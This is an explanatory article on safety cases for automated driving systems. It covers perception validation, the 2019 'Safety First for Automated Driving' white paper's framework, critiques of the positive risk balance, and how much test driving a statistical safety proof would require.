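# Safety arguments for automated driving and the validation of perception systems

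## Automated driving, perception and the idea of a safety case

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving a road vehicle, for part or all of a trip. Nobody in the car has to supervise an ADS while it drives, so its developer has to show that the vehicle is safe enough for public roads without that supervision. Developers usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

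Much of that argument concerns perception, the part of an ADS that turns sensor data into a description of the objects and free space around the vehicle. If the description omits a pedestrian, the rest of the system plans as if that pedestrian were not there. Carmakers, suppliers and robotaxi companies have published frameworks for arguing that an ADS is safe. The best known is *Safety First for Automated Driving*, by Wood, Robbel and colleagues (2019), a white paper from eleven companies including BMW, Volkswagen, Baidu and Intel.

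### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an association of engineers, which sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, by the roles the design gives to the human and the system. SAE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish the scheme jointly as *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

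At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed at the same time, while the driver supervises it constantly and does everything else. At Level 3 the system performs the entire "dynamic driving task", which also includes watching the surroundings, responding to objects, planning maneuvers and signaling. The person behind the wheel no longer has to supervise but must be ready to take over on request, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it issues the request. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person ready to take over. If a part fails, or the car leaves the conditions it can handle, the ADS itself performs a minimal risk maneuver, such as pulling onto the shoulder, to bring the car to a stable, stopped state. A Level 5 system does the same, without limits on where the car can drive.

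An automation level describes a system's design and indicates little about its quality. Some Level 3 systems can stop on the shoulder by themselves when there is one, but they remain Level 3 because they cannot be guaranteed to do so everywhere.

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for perception. When a Level 2 car fails to detect a pedestrian, the driver is still responsible for noticing and braking. At Level 3, the driver may be reading email, and the system will not issue a takeover request for a pedestrian it has not detected.

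Any claim about an ADS also depends on where it drives. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that engineers design it for. Wood and colleagues describe a Level 3 "Traffic Jam Pilot" that drives at up to 60 km/h on structurally separated roads, behind another vehicle, in dry daylight above freezing. It would typically meet no pedestrians or cyclists, so its safety argument can treat a pedestrian as a rare exception. Their Level 4 "Urban Pilot" drives at up to 70 km/h in cities, where it routinely meets pedestrians, and its passengers may be unable to drive at all. Narrowing the ODD makes safety easier to show but makes the system available less often.

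### From sensor to brake

Take an urban ADS traveling at 50 km/h. Some way ahead, a pedestrian steps off the curb between two parked vans.

Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the scene. Perception software finds objects in each stream of data, and sensor fusion merges the results into one list of objects, such as a person 30 meters ahead walking left to right. A prediction module estimates where that person will be over the next few seconds. A planning module computes a path and speed that avoid the person and obey traffic law, and motion control converts the plan into steering and brake commands. Some developers replace much of this chain with an end-to-end model, a single trained network that maps sensor data to a driving path or to controls without a separately specified perception component.

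A delay in detection, at the start of the chain, increases the distance the car needs to stop. At 50 km/h the car covers almost 14 meters a second, and braking hard on a dry road takes roughly another 14 meters. If detection comes half a second late, the car travels 7 meters further before it starts to brake.

Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, reduce the chain to sense, plan and act, in a loop with the environment. The car's actions affect which situations it meets later, so a mistake can stay hidden for a while. In their example, the ADS approaches a pedestrian at the roadside too fast to brake in time if the pedestrian steps out, but nobody will notice the error unless that happens.

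### What a detector takes in and puts out

The component that finds the pedestrian is usually a deep neural network, a large mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in successive layers. It takes in a camera image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, and produces a list of detections. Each detection has a box (in the simplest case, four numbers that mark a rectangle in the image), a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. For the person between the vans, the network might produce a box 40 pixels wide and 110 high, the class "pedestrian" and a confidence of 0.83. Unless somebody checks the scores against data, there is no guarantee that detections with a confidence of 0.83 are right 83 percent of the time.

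The software then discards every detection that scores below some threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, it discards a pedestrian at dusk who scores 0.45. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 keeps the pedestrian, but also keeps more shadows and signposts mislabeled as people. Both missed and false detections can hurt someone. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) includes in its hazard analysis both a collision because the car cannot brake fully before an obstacle and an emergency stop for an object that does not exist.

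A neural network learns to detect pedestrians from a large set of images in which people have drawn the correct bounding boxes. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until its output comes close to those boxes. Because no programmer specifies what a pedestrian looks like, an engineer cannot read through the finished network to find the pedestrians it will miss. Wood and colleagues listed the safety assurance of machine learning among the problems for which the standards of 2019 offered no solution.

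### Verification and validation

Developers check a system through verification and validation, two terms that people often confuse. Verification means checking that the system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that it is safe enough in real use, including in situations nobody specified.

Suppose a perception system is required to "detect a standing adult at 60 meters in daylight in 99 percent of camera frames." Engineers can verify on a test track that a detector meets this requirement. Validation means checking whether it was the right requirement. It doesn't mention children, wheelchair users or people carrying something as large as a mattress, so a detector could meet it and still miss all three. According to Wood and colleagues, verification typically gives fast feedback during development, while validation comes later, takes longer and normally relies on statistics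 from a large number of tests.

### Faults, shortfalls and attacks

The car might fail to brake for the pedestrian for several quite different reasons, and the industry has split them into separate disciplines.

Functional safety deals with faults in electronics or software, such as a loose camera cable or a processor crash. The goal of the relevant standard, ISO 26262, is the absence of unreasonable risk from such faults. "Unreasonable" means unacceptable in a given context by the moral standards of society, so the definition depends on a social judgment that measurement cannot provide. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) points out that a vehicle that fully satisfies ISO 26262 can still cause accidents if its behavioral logic is wrong.

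In that second case, the camera works as its maker intended and the software runs without a bug, but the pedestrian disappears in the glare of a low sun. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the absence of unreasonable risk when nothing is broken but the design is inadequate. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, traces such hazards to "functional insufficiencies" of specification or of performance. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives a perception example of each: a detection range badly chosen for the ODD, and a detector that misses too many of the obstacles within its range.

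Cybersecurity deals with people who want the system to fail. Wood and colleagues use checksums to show how this differs from safety engineering. Safety engineers attach checksums to data to catch random corruption, but an attacker who alters the data can compute a new checksum, so security engineers use cryptographic hashes and secret keys. The two disciplines can also conflict. For example, switching to a reduced mode is good practice after a fault, but an attacker may want to trigger that switch.

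### The SOTIF grid

An insufficiency can exist in a product for years without harming anyone. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions* (2024) describes a radar with too narrow a field of view, which tracks the car in front without difficulty on a straight road but detects it late on a curve. The curve is the triggering condition because it activates the insufficiency, which leads to hazardous behavior by the vehicle. Whether a crash follows also depends on other traffic, since the car in front may accelerate or change lanes in time.

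ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behavior. That gives four areas, shown here with invented examples for the pedestrian detector:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: an adult crosses in clear daylight, and the detector finds the person early in every test. | Area 2: low sun stands behind the pedestrian, and the team has recordings in which the detector loses the person. |
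| **Unknown** | Area 4: a person crosses on stilts. Nobody has tested it, and the detector would cope. | Area 3: a person crosses behind a large sheet of reflective foil. Nobody has thought of it, and the detector would miss the person. |

The scenarios in the bottom row are no longer strictly unknown, because writing a scenario down makes it known. In practice, the method relies on this change. Engineers look for scenarios in Area 3, which move into Area 2 once found, and then change the design or restrict the ODD until the scenarios belong in Area 1. Wood and colleagues assign verification to Area 2 and validation, through endurance tests, road driving and simulation, to Area 3.

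*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) stresses that the areas reflect the number of scenarios, not their risk. One hazardous scenario that occurs every evening at sunset can contribute more risk than a thousand that each occur once in a decade. If a developer reports having closed 500 known scenarios, the public learns little unless it also knows how often each one occurs and how severe the outcome would be. No such list can exist for Area 3, so the developer has to show statistically that the remaining hazardous scenarios are rare enough. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 methods that the standard suggests for evaluating this residual risk.

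### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case combines a claim (for instance, that the car is safe toward pedestrians), evidence such as test results and design analyses, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. The argument is the easiest part to leave out, and test reports can't replace it, however many there are. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward a Harmonized Approach* that developers of automated vehicles can no longer just collect the documents that their safety process produces, but must also explain how those documents show that the risk is acceptable.

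Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Its main symbols stand for goals (claims), strategies (ways of splitting a goal into smaller ones), context and solutions (references to evidence). One kind of arrow means "supported by" and another "in context of". In words, a tiny example for the pedestrian could run:

- **Goal 1:** The ADS is acceptably safe toward pedestrians who cross ahead of it.
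- **Context:** City streets at up to 50 km/h, in daylight, without snow.
- **Strategy:** Argue separately over perception, prediction, planning and braking.
- **Goal 2:** Perception detects a crossing pedestrian early enough for the car to stop.
- **Solution:** Results on 10,000 recorded crossings, compared with reference data (an independent and more accurate record of the same scenes).

Three further goals, for prediction, planning and braking, would stand beside Goal 2. GSN marks undeveloped branches with a diamond, so a reader can see where the argument is incomplete. The layout also makes it easier to object to a particular step. For example, the recordings show that the detector worked in those 10,000 crossings, but Goal 2 also requires an argument that the crossings represent the streets in the context line. Safety engineers call this a confidence argument, and Loba and colleagues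 want one in every safety case for an automated vehicle.

Krook and colleagues show what happens when the top goal gets a number. Drawing on Swedish injury data, they set a minimum average time between collisions with pedestrians for each band of impact speed, from 100,000 hours for impacts below 10 km/h to 1,000,000,000 hours for those above 40 km/h. They then assume how often a pedestrian appears in the road: on a 50 km/h urban street, once in 1,000 hours of driving. The largest acceptable probability of a collision per encounter is the ratio of the two, so for the most severe band

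1,000 hours ÷ 1,000,000,000 hours = 1 in 1,000,000.

Ten thousand recorded crossings cannot establish a rate that low. Developers therefore break the goal down into component requirements small enough to test. They must then show that meeting all of these requirements implies that the whole car meets its own. Krook and colleagues propose proving this mathematically. Such a proof covers models of the components, so the developer still has to show that the real camera and network behave as modelled.

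None of this settles what a good safety case for an ADS must contain. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez et al., 2023) found no consensus on one method or set of metrics. Companies have published white papers that fill part of this gap.

### What an industry white paper is

In a white paper in this field, firms set out how they think a problem should be handled. They write it about products they intend to sell, and no authority has to approve it. Audi called the 2019 white paper a "non-binding organized framework" in its press release, *Automotive and Mobility Industry Leaders Publish First-of-its-Kind Framework*.

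A technical standard passes through a committee and formal approval, but it too is voluntary until a regulation requires adherence to it. The joint SAE and ISO taxonomy carries a notice that its use is "entirely voluntary". The 2019 white paper was meant to contribute to future standards, and it states that it is not itself a minimum or maximum standard. It also allows each of the eleven companies that employed Wood and colleagues to deviate from its content "in any way" and use whatever processes suit it best. The white paper is thus good evidence of what engineers from these companies could agree on in 2019, but it does not show that any car on the road follows it.

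## How the 2019 white paper argues from its safety goal to the sensors

Work on *Safety First for Automated Driving* began in autumn 2018, and the eleven companies published it on 2 July 2019. Sixty safety specialists wrote its 157 pages, according to slides by Wood and colleagues. The specialists worked for carmakers (Audi, BMW, Daimler, FCA and Volkswagen), suppliers (Aptiv, Continental and Infineon), the map company HERE, the chipmaker Intel and the Chinese technology company Baidu. They wanted to collect existing methods and add a fuller discussion of verification and validation.

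Wood and colleagues describe their approach as a baseline that does not define a complete and safe product, and they decline to call it a minimum or maximum standard. When Continental presented the work in Budapest in September 2019, it added that the safety case for a real product always needs further measures, which depend heavily on the product's operational design domain (ODD).

The argument starts with a goal for the whole vehicle and works down through principles, capabilities, and hardware and software elements to a generic architecture. A separate chapter covers testing.

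### The goal

The goal is a positive risk balance, meaning that automated vehicles cause less harm overall than average human drivers. Wood and colleagues take this goal from a June 2017 recommendation by the German transport ministry's Ethics Commission on automated driving.

Average human drivers are a fairly demanding safety benchmark. Humans at least partly cause over 98 percent of German traffic accidents, but the white paper also gives an average of 300,000 km between crashes of any severity, and a person drives about 700,000 km in a lifetime. Fatal crashes occur on average once every 228 million km in the United States and once every 661 million km on the German Autobahn.

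Whether an ADS is safer than human drivers depends on where those humans drive. By these figures, an ADS with one fatal crash every 400 million km would be safer than the average American driver but more dangerous than ordinary drivers on the Autobahn. The companies therefore compare their vehicles with human drivers within the same ODD. They also include the moments just before and after a human takes over, since automation can leave a driver less attentive.

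The balance covers all situations together. As an invented example, suppose that human drivers in a city seriously injure 100 people a year, 95 in common situations and 5 in rare ones. If automated vehicles driving the same distance injured 60 in common situations and 6 in rare ones, the total would fall to 66, and the balance would be positive even though rare situations had become slightly more dangerous. Wood and colleagues explicitly accept that a "slightly negative safety balance" in rare scenarios may be tolerable if the overall balance stays positive.

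### Twelve principles

Below the goal stand twelve principles, here in a phrase each:

- **Safe operation:** cope with the loss of a component without creating danger.
- **Safety layer:** recognize the system's limits and react to reduce the risk.
- **Operational design domain:** recognize when the car is reaching the limits of its ODD, and handle the situations typical within it.
- **Behavior in traffic:** drive predictably and obey traffic rules.
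- **User responsibility:** make clear to users which mode is active and which tasks remain theirs.
- **Vehicle-initiated handover:** request a takeover clearly, and minimize the risk if nobody responds.
- **Operator-initiated handover:** switch on or off only after an explicit action by the operator.
- **Interdependency between operator and ADS:** take into account how automation affects the driver, even just after it ends.
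- **Data recording:** record the state of the ADS around an incident, within privacy law.
- **Security:** protect the ADS from attack.
- **Passive safety:** protect occupants in new seating positions and new kinds of crash.
- **Safety assessment:** use verification and validation to ensure that the vehicle meets its safety goals.

In their conclusion, Wood and colleagues write that they derived these principles from the positive risk balance, but their account of the sources suggests a looser connection. They compiled the list from publications by authorities, accident investigators, insurers and others, including the Ethics Commission. The principles are sensible, but the white paper doesn't show that a car that satisfies all twelve will injure fewer people than human drivers do. None of the principles mentions perception, which the paper introduces at the next level of the argument.

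### Thirteen capabilities

An ADS needs certain basic abilities to comply with the principles. Wood and colleagues call these capabilities and divide them into two groups. The car can do without a "fail-safe" capability, either because losing it poses little danger or because a "fail-degraded" capability covers for it. Fail-degraded capabilities have to keep working at some level after a failure, until the car reaches a state in which the ADS can safely switch off.

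| Fail-safe | Fail-degraded |
|---|---|
| FS_1: Determine location | FD_1: Ensure that the operator can control the vehicle |
| FS_2: Perceive relevant objects | FD_2: Detect when the degraded mode is unavailable |
| FS_3: Predict how those objects will behave | FD_3: Change modes safely and keep the operator aware of the mode |
| FS_4: Create a collision-free and lawful driving plan | FD_4: React to poor performance and failures by degrading |
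| FS_5: Execute the plan | FD_5: Reduce performance when a failure occurs |
| FS_6: Communicate and interact with other road users | FD_6: Drive in degraded mode within tighter limits |
| FS_7: Determine if specified nominal performance is not achieved | |

A matrix in the white paper links each capability to the principles it serves. All thirteen capabilities are necessary for safe operation, but the authors add that they are not sufficient.

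FS_2, the capability to perceive objects, is in the group of capabilities that a car can do without. The generic architecture makes the sensors' contribution to degraded driving optional because some products respond to a severe failure simply by stopping. A car that continues in degraded mode still needs to perceive objects.

### From FS_2 to cameras, radar and lidar

FS_2 requires the automated driving system to perceive everything its behavior depends on, giving priority to whatever it is most likely to hit. It must perceive road users, road boundaries, traffic signals and obstacles above "a critical size", among other things. The white paper then assigns this task to elements. It describes twenty elements, from sensors to the power supply.

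Wood and colleagues considered no single type of sensor adequate. A camera captures the most information and is the main sensor for telling a pedestrian from a signpost, but it measures distance imprecisely and works poorly in bad weather. Lidar measures shapes precisely and is moderately sensitive to conditions. Radar works well in bad weather and measures moving objects precisely if they reflect its signal well enough. Ultrasonic sensors cover the closest range, and microphones pick up warning signals, such as those at railway crossings.

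The white paper recommends at least two measurement technologies, if not three, so that most objects are detected by more than one. In later slides, Wood and colleagues call for at least three.

Sensor fusion combines the sensors' data with the car's own motion and its position on a detailed map. The result is a "present world model", which prediction and planning use. The white paper treats the map as another sensor because it can supply fixed features that onboard sensors detect poorly. Traffic lights were a weak point in 2019 because only a camera could detect their state. A second source for that information required communication from the roadside infrastructure.

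A second channel adds little if it fails together with the first. In a common-cause failure, one condition defeats several supposedly independent channels. For example, heavy fog might degrade both a camera and a lidar. Wood and colleagues therefore want engineers to separate redundant elements and consider building them differently. They also want "reasonable evidence" that these elements are independent, but they do not specify how much evidence is reasonable.

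### When perception falls short

FS_7 covers cases where the ADS performs worse than specified. The generic architecture attaches performance and failure monitors to its elements. These report to the ADS Mode Manager, which determines how the car should respond.

The white paper's Highway Pilot, a Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h, shows the sequence. Suppose slush covers one of its sensors:

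1. The sensor detects that it is blind, or sensor fusion finds that its data no longer agree with those of the other sensors. A monitor reports the problem (FS_7).
2. The ADS Mode Manager selects a response (FD_4). For reduced sensor vision, this is to slow to 80 km/h.
3. The planner allows for the shorter perception range (FD_5), and the car stays in its lane and continues to avoid collisions (FD_6). The example architecture contains a second set of sensors, with its own fusion, prediction and planning, for this purpose.
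4. If the sensor becomes clean again, the car returns to normal operation. Otherwise the ADS can ask the driver to take over or stop the car in its lane.

A minimal risk maneuver takes the car from one of these states to another. Wood and colleagues use "minimal risk condition" more broadly than was common at the time. Besides a standstill, it includes limited driving at 80 km/h and a completed takeover by the driver.

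The sequence depends on its first step, detecting the failure. A monitor can detect a covered lens fairly easily, but when a clean camera's neural network overlooks a pedestrian, the camera shows no internal sign of a fault. If lidar registers an object in the same place, fusion can flag the disagreement, and the white paper lists such cross-checks among the benefits of fusion. If both sensors miss the pedestrian, there is no disagreement to trigger a monitor. The white paper requires detection early enough for a safe reaction and leaves it to each developer to show that the monitors achieve this.

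### The same capability on two kinds of road

FS_2 has the same wording for every vehicle, but "relevant objects" depends on the product. The Traffic Jam Pilot and the Urban Pilot place very different demands on perception:

| | Traffic Jam Pilot (Level 3) | Urban Pilot (Level 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main objects | The vehicle ahead and lane markings | Many kinds of road user, often hidden from view, plus traffic lights and complex road layouts |
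| Sensor coverage | Chiefly to the front | 360 degrees, with a greater vertical range and more redundancy |
| Location | Whether the car is on a highway | Precise position, including the distance to a stop line |
| Prediction | The vehicle ahead keeps its current state unless it deviates | People and vehicles may move in many directions |
| Response to a problem | Ask the driver to take over, or stop in the lane | Slow to 15 km/h and stop in a safe place, or stop at once in the lane |

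The last response listed for the Urban Pilot is an immediate stop without collision avoidance. The car can do this without working perception, but it may hit something while braking.

The Traffic Jam Pilot still has to detect pedestrians despite its narrow ODD. Wood and colleagues want its sensors to recognize violations of the ODD, such as a person walking on the highway. When an ADS misjudges whether it is inside its ODD, they consider the error relevant to safety only if it wrongly concludes that it is still inside. The car then keeps driving in conditions for which nobody has shown it to be safe, whereas the opposite error only makes it hand over or stop safely when it did not have to.

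### Three steps of testing and five challenges

The design half of the white paper explains how to build a car that ought to be safe, and the testing half gives three steps for gathering evidence that it is.

Engineers first verify that the design meets the requirements from the levels above. They then validate it statistically, because no team can foresee every combination of sun angle, clothing and obstructing objects. A statistical claim holds only for the system they tested. If they change the function during validation, they have to repeat every test that the change may have affected, so Wood and colleagues advise making as few changes as possible once validation has started. In the third step, the company monitors cars in the field and corrects problems. An example scale rates safety impact from 1 to 4, and a rating of 4 means disabling the function immediately.

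The authors list five challenges that set this work apart from testing driver assistance, and propose a response to each:

1. **Statistical proof without a driver.** With no supervising driver to correct mistakes, developers have to show that the system itself drives safely, across far more scenarios. The proposed response combines road tests, tests of selected scenarios and field monitoring. For perception, the road tests use the final sensors alongside reference sensors.
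2. **Handover to a driver.** Developers have to test people as well as machines. The white paper outlines a sequence that starts with simulation and moves through driving simulators and proving grounds to public roads, with expert drivers before trained customers.
3. **Scenarios not yet known in traffic.** Automated cars from different makers will meet one another, and some people will deliberately provoke them. Simulated fleets with varied driving behavior can reveal some of the consequences.
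4. **Many versions of the same system.** Workshops replace damaged parts and companies update software. Engineers need to trace each change, even to a single line of code, to the capabilities it affects.
5. **Machine learning.** A trained network cannot be taken apart and tested piece by piece, so engineers have to test it as a whole. The authors add a design process for neural networks in an appendix.

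Heavy fog shows why the white paper combines several kinds of test. A proving ground cannot reproduce it, and a simulation with an imperfect sensor model proves little. Open roads provide real fog, but the test team has to wait for it and cannot control what else happens there.

### Traceability without pass marks

When the white paper appeared, Audi promised in its press release "clear traceability that proves AVs to be 'safer than the average driver'". The paper does provide traceability. If a supplier changes the camera in an Urban Pilot, an engineer can follow the links from that camera to sensor fusion, FS_2 and the principles that FS_2 serves to decide which tests to repeat. A missing link would also reveal a requirement that nobody had assigned to a component.

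Traceability does not amount to proof, however, and Wood and colleagues set no numerical target for perception. They say the Traffic Jam Pilot should detect the vehicle ahead with the "highest possible dependability", and their appendix on neural networks lists "What is the required detection rate?" among the questions for developers to answer themselves. They are more specific about the driver interface, citing an older code of practice under which 20 out of 20 test subjects have to respond adequately in each scenario.

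The authors left out a universal minimum standard because systems, ODDs and technology vary so much. This was reasonable, since the detection range and reliability that suffice behind another car at 60 km/h would not be enough at a city crossing. Any figure would also have rested on little experience because, by their account, the available solutions were immature and nobody had deployed them. They called the white paper a first version and wanted the next one to describe solutions in more detail, possibly with confidence levels.

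The white paper's framework sets no pass marks, so a company cannot fail it. Suppose one company's detector misses one crossing pedestrian in a hundred thousand, and another's misses one in a hundred. Both companies could complete every step of the argument from the risk balance to the camera, run all the recommended kinds of test and describe their process as consistent with the white paper. A regulator would need some other basis for rejecting the second company's car.

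The variety of designs explains why the white paper gives no single number for all vehicles, but it doesn't explain as well why the paper gives no number at all. Engineers can derive a limit for a given ODD, as the later calculation by Krook and colleagues shows. The white paper defines the Traffic Jam Pilot's ODD down to the temperature, so it could have included one such calculation, even with provisional figures, to show readers how to get from "fewer injuries than human drivers" to a requirement for a camera.

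### Objections to the risk balance itself

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and the law professor William Widen question whether a better average is enough. They discuss the industry's use of such goals in general and keep a positive risk balance as one of six criteria. The others are to avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups, avoid negligent driving, conform to industry safety standards, meet regulators' requirements on specific risks, and address ethical and equity concerns.

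The point about shifting risk is the most troublesome one for the white paper. In the invented city above, injuries in rare situations rose from 5 to 6 while the total fell by a third. If those situations mostly involve wheelchair users, this small group faces more risk while everyone else faces less. Wood and colleagues give no figure for "slightly" or "rare", and none of their twelve principles concerns how risk is spread among road users.

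The human baseline is also open to dispute. Koopman (2023) notes that the American average, which for 2019 includes 36,096 deaths, also covers drunk drivers, speeders and people without seat belts. That average is easier to beat than a sober, careful driver. He compares the risk balance with other ways of choosing a safety goal. One of them, "as low as reasonably practicable", requires a developer to reduce each identified risk unless the cost is extreme. Under that rule, a company that knew its detector missed pedestrians at dusk could not excuse the weakness by pointing to fewer crashes at noon.

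Some dangerous behavior barely shows up in injury statistics. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives the examples of robotaxis that blocked fire trucks, passed stopped school buses or drove against traffic. Koopman (2024) therefore wants a safety case to rule out behavior that would justify a recall, even if the net risk is acceptable. The white paper partly addresses this, because its principle on behavior in traffic covers obeying traffic rules regardless of accident statistics.

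Others have proposed a numerical threshold for the overall goal. In June 2026 Families for Safe Streets, an American advocacy group founded by relatives of people killed or seriously hurt in traffic, called for automated vehicles to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average before full commercial deployment. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* explains why such a figure is hard to choose. If the requirement is too lax, automated vehicles will cause crashes that would not otherwise have happened, but if it is too strict, human drivers will go on causing crashes that automated vehicles would have avoided. Regulators could refuse a vehicle for falling short of a factor of ten, but developers would still have to work out what that factor requires of a pedestrian detector.

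## How much driving a statistical proof would need

The most obvious way to show that an ADS is safer than human drivers is to drive it a long way and count the crashes. A short calculation using the white paper's figures for human driving gives the distance needed.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose an ADS crashes at a constant average rate of r crashes per kilometer. The probability that it drives n kilometers without a crash is then e^(−rn), which shrinks as n grows. A developer wants to show, with confidence C, that the true rate is below r. The test has to be so long that a car with rate r would get through it without a crash with a probability of only 1 − C:

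e^(−rn) = 1 − C, and therefore n = −ln(1 − C) / r.

At 95 percent confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. The car has to cover three times the average distance between human crashes without having one itself. The human figures that Wood and colleagues give lead to these distances:

| Human benchmark | Average distance between events | Event-free distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crash of any severity | 300,000 km | 0.9 million km |
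| Fatal crash, United States | 228 million km | 683 million km |
| Fatal crash, German Autobahn | 661 million km | 2 billion km |

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 40 km/h would cover the first distance in nine or ten days and the second in more than 19 years.

The confidence level limits how often a car no better than the benchmark passes by luck, but a safer car can still fail. A car that crashes half as often as human drivers has only a 22 percent chance of completing the test without a crash, and one that crashes a tenth as often still fails about one time in four. The developer can plan from the start to tolerate one crash, but the test distance then rises from 3 to 4.7 times the average distance human drivers cover between crashes, or about 1.1 billion km for fatal crashes in the United States. The developer may not extend a failed test, because that would give a substandard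 system another opportunity to pass by chance, as Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*.

### What the formula takes for granted

The calculation treats crashes as independent events with a constant average rate. Real risk varies from one road to the next, but the calculation still holds if the test contains the same mix of roads, weather and traffic as later use. If the mix differs, even a long test can be weak evidence. For example, a million kilometers driven in dry Arizona daylight do little to show that a system would be safe in Hamburg in November.

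The car must also stay the same, which is why the white paper advises making few changes during validation. If a company has completed 600 of its 683 million kilometers when it releases new software that brakes better for cyclists, the count for the new release, strictly speaking, starts at zero. To keep the 600 million, the company has to show that the change made nothing else worse. That is especially hard for a retrained neural network, because retraining can also affect how it detects objects other than cyclists. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes can significantly alter a system's behavior.

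### The RAND estimate

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for American roads in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND. They used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and arrived at 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death. This is shorter than the 683 million km above because their benchmark of one death per 148 million km is less demanding than the white paper's one fatal crash per 228 million km.

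They regarded 275 million miles as a floor, since real automated vehicles will sometimes kill people. They calculated that a fleet whose fatality rate is 20 percent below that of human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate is lower. That would take 100 cars about 500 years of nonstop driving at 25 miles an hour. If the improvement is only 5 percent, the distance grows to 215 billion miles. Less driving is needed for more frequent events. Showing a 20 percent reduction would take 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes.

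The safety of human drivers is also hard to measure. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25 percent of injuries and 60 percent of crashes go unreported, and note that the American fatality rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all based their estimates on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for low crash numbers. The objection hardly affects the estimate of 11 billion miles, because about 99 deaths would be expected over that distance, but it matters for very safe cars. For a car with 90 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, the RAND formula gives about 70 million miles, well below the 275 million that the exact calculation requires even if nobody dies.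 The shortest distances on that RAND curve are therefore too optimistic.

### Several million kilometers and a gap of 400

Wood and colleagues quote the RAND report and accept that road tests alone cannot provide high confidence about injuries and deaths. They consider it appropriate to test Level 3 systems with at least as much real-world driving as current Level 2 systems, which for the Highway Pilot means "several million kilometers".

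Suppose the Highway Pilot drives five million kilometers without a crash. At 95 percent confidence, that shows a rate below one crash per 1.7 million km, which is well below the human rate for crashes of any severity. Demonstrating the Autobahn rate for fatal crashes would take 400 times as much driving. The comparison with Level 2 is also a strange basis for the number, because a Level 2 car has a driver who corrects its mistakes. Even so, Betschinske and colleagues found nearly the same sentence in the draft of a later ISO document, ISO/TS 5083.

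The white paper proposes several methods to close the gap, and each replaces kilometers with an assumption.

**Equivalence classes** are groups of situations that engineers treat as alike, so that a few tests stand for all of them. Wood and colleagues describe a traffic situation in six layers: the street, signs and markings, roadworks, road users, weather and light, and digital information such as maps. Five variants per layer would give 15,625 classes, and ten tests per class would make 156,250 tests, which is feasible in simulation. The method assumes that the car behaves the same way throughout a class. But a detector might find a pedestrian in a plain coat and miss one in a patterned coat, even though both belong to the class "adult, dusk, dry road". Betschinske and colleagues report that behavior does not generally vary smoothly between tested values, and found no agreed threshold for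 sufficient coverage. Engineers also need to know how often each class occurs to convert test results into a crash rate.

Such tests are good at exposing a bad system. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of 14 required competencies and had an estimated crash rate of one per 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human average. A few days of driving on the road would probably also reveal that a car was this dangerous. Proof requires much more driving when the car is about as good as a human driver.

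**Surrogate measures** are events that happen more often than injuries and should rise and fall with them. The white paper's example is breaking traffic rules, which may be harmless on an empty street but will cause harm when other people are present. The paper takes the idea from a framework that RAND developed after Uber's self-driving unit asked for one in 2017. Using a surrogate assumes that it relates to injuries in a known way. That relationship may differ for an ADS, which can obey every speed limit and still overlook a particular kind of pedestrian.

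Extreme value analysis fits a curve to the closest encounters in ordinary driving and extrapolates to the point of collision. According to Betschinske and colleagues, researchers have used it to produce estimates that match real accident statistics, with far less driving than a zero-failure test needs. The estimates depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness.

**Decomposition into elements** means testing perception, planning and braking separately and combining the results. It assumes that engineers know how failures combine. Two sensors that each miss one object in a thousand miss one in a million together only if their errors are independent.

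Simulation depends on models being accurate where it matters. Betschinske and colleagues consider current models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles too imperfect to replace road driving completely. Reprocessing, in which engineers replay recorded sensor data through new software, avoids some of this problem and can make a new test drive unnecessary after each software change. It does not help in the same way if the camera or its mounting position changes.

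**Field data**, collected by monitoring the cars after release, can eventually supply the missing kilometers if the public accepts some uncertainty in the meantime. Kalra and Paddock thought this uncertainty might be unavoidable and suggested pilot programs in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability.

### Validation targets under ISO 21448

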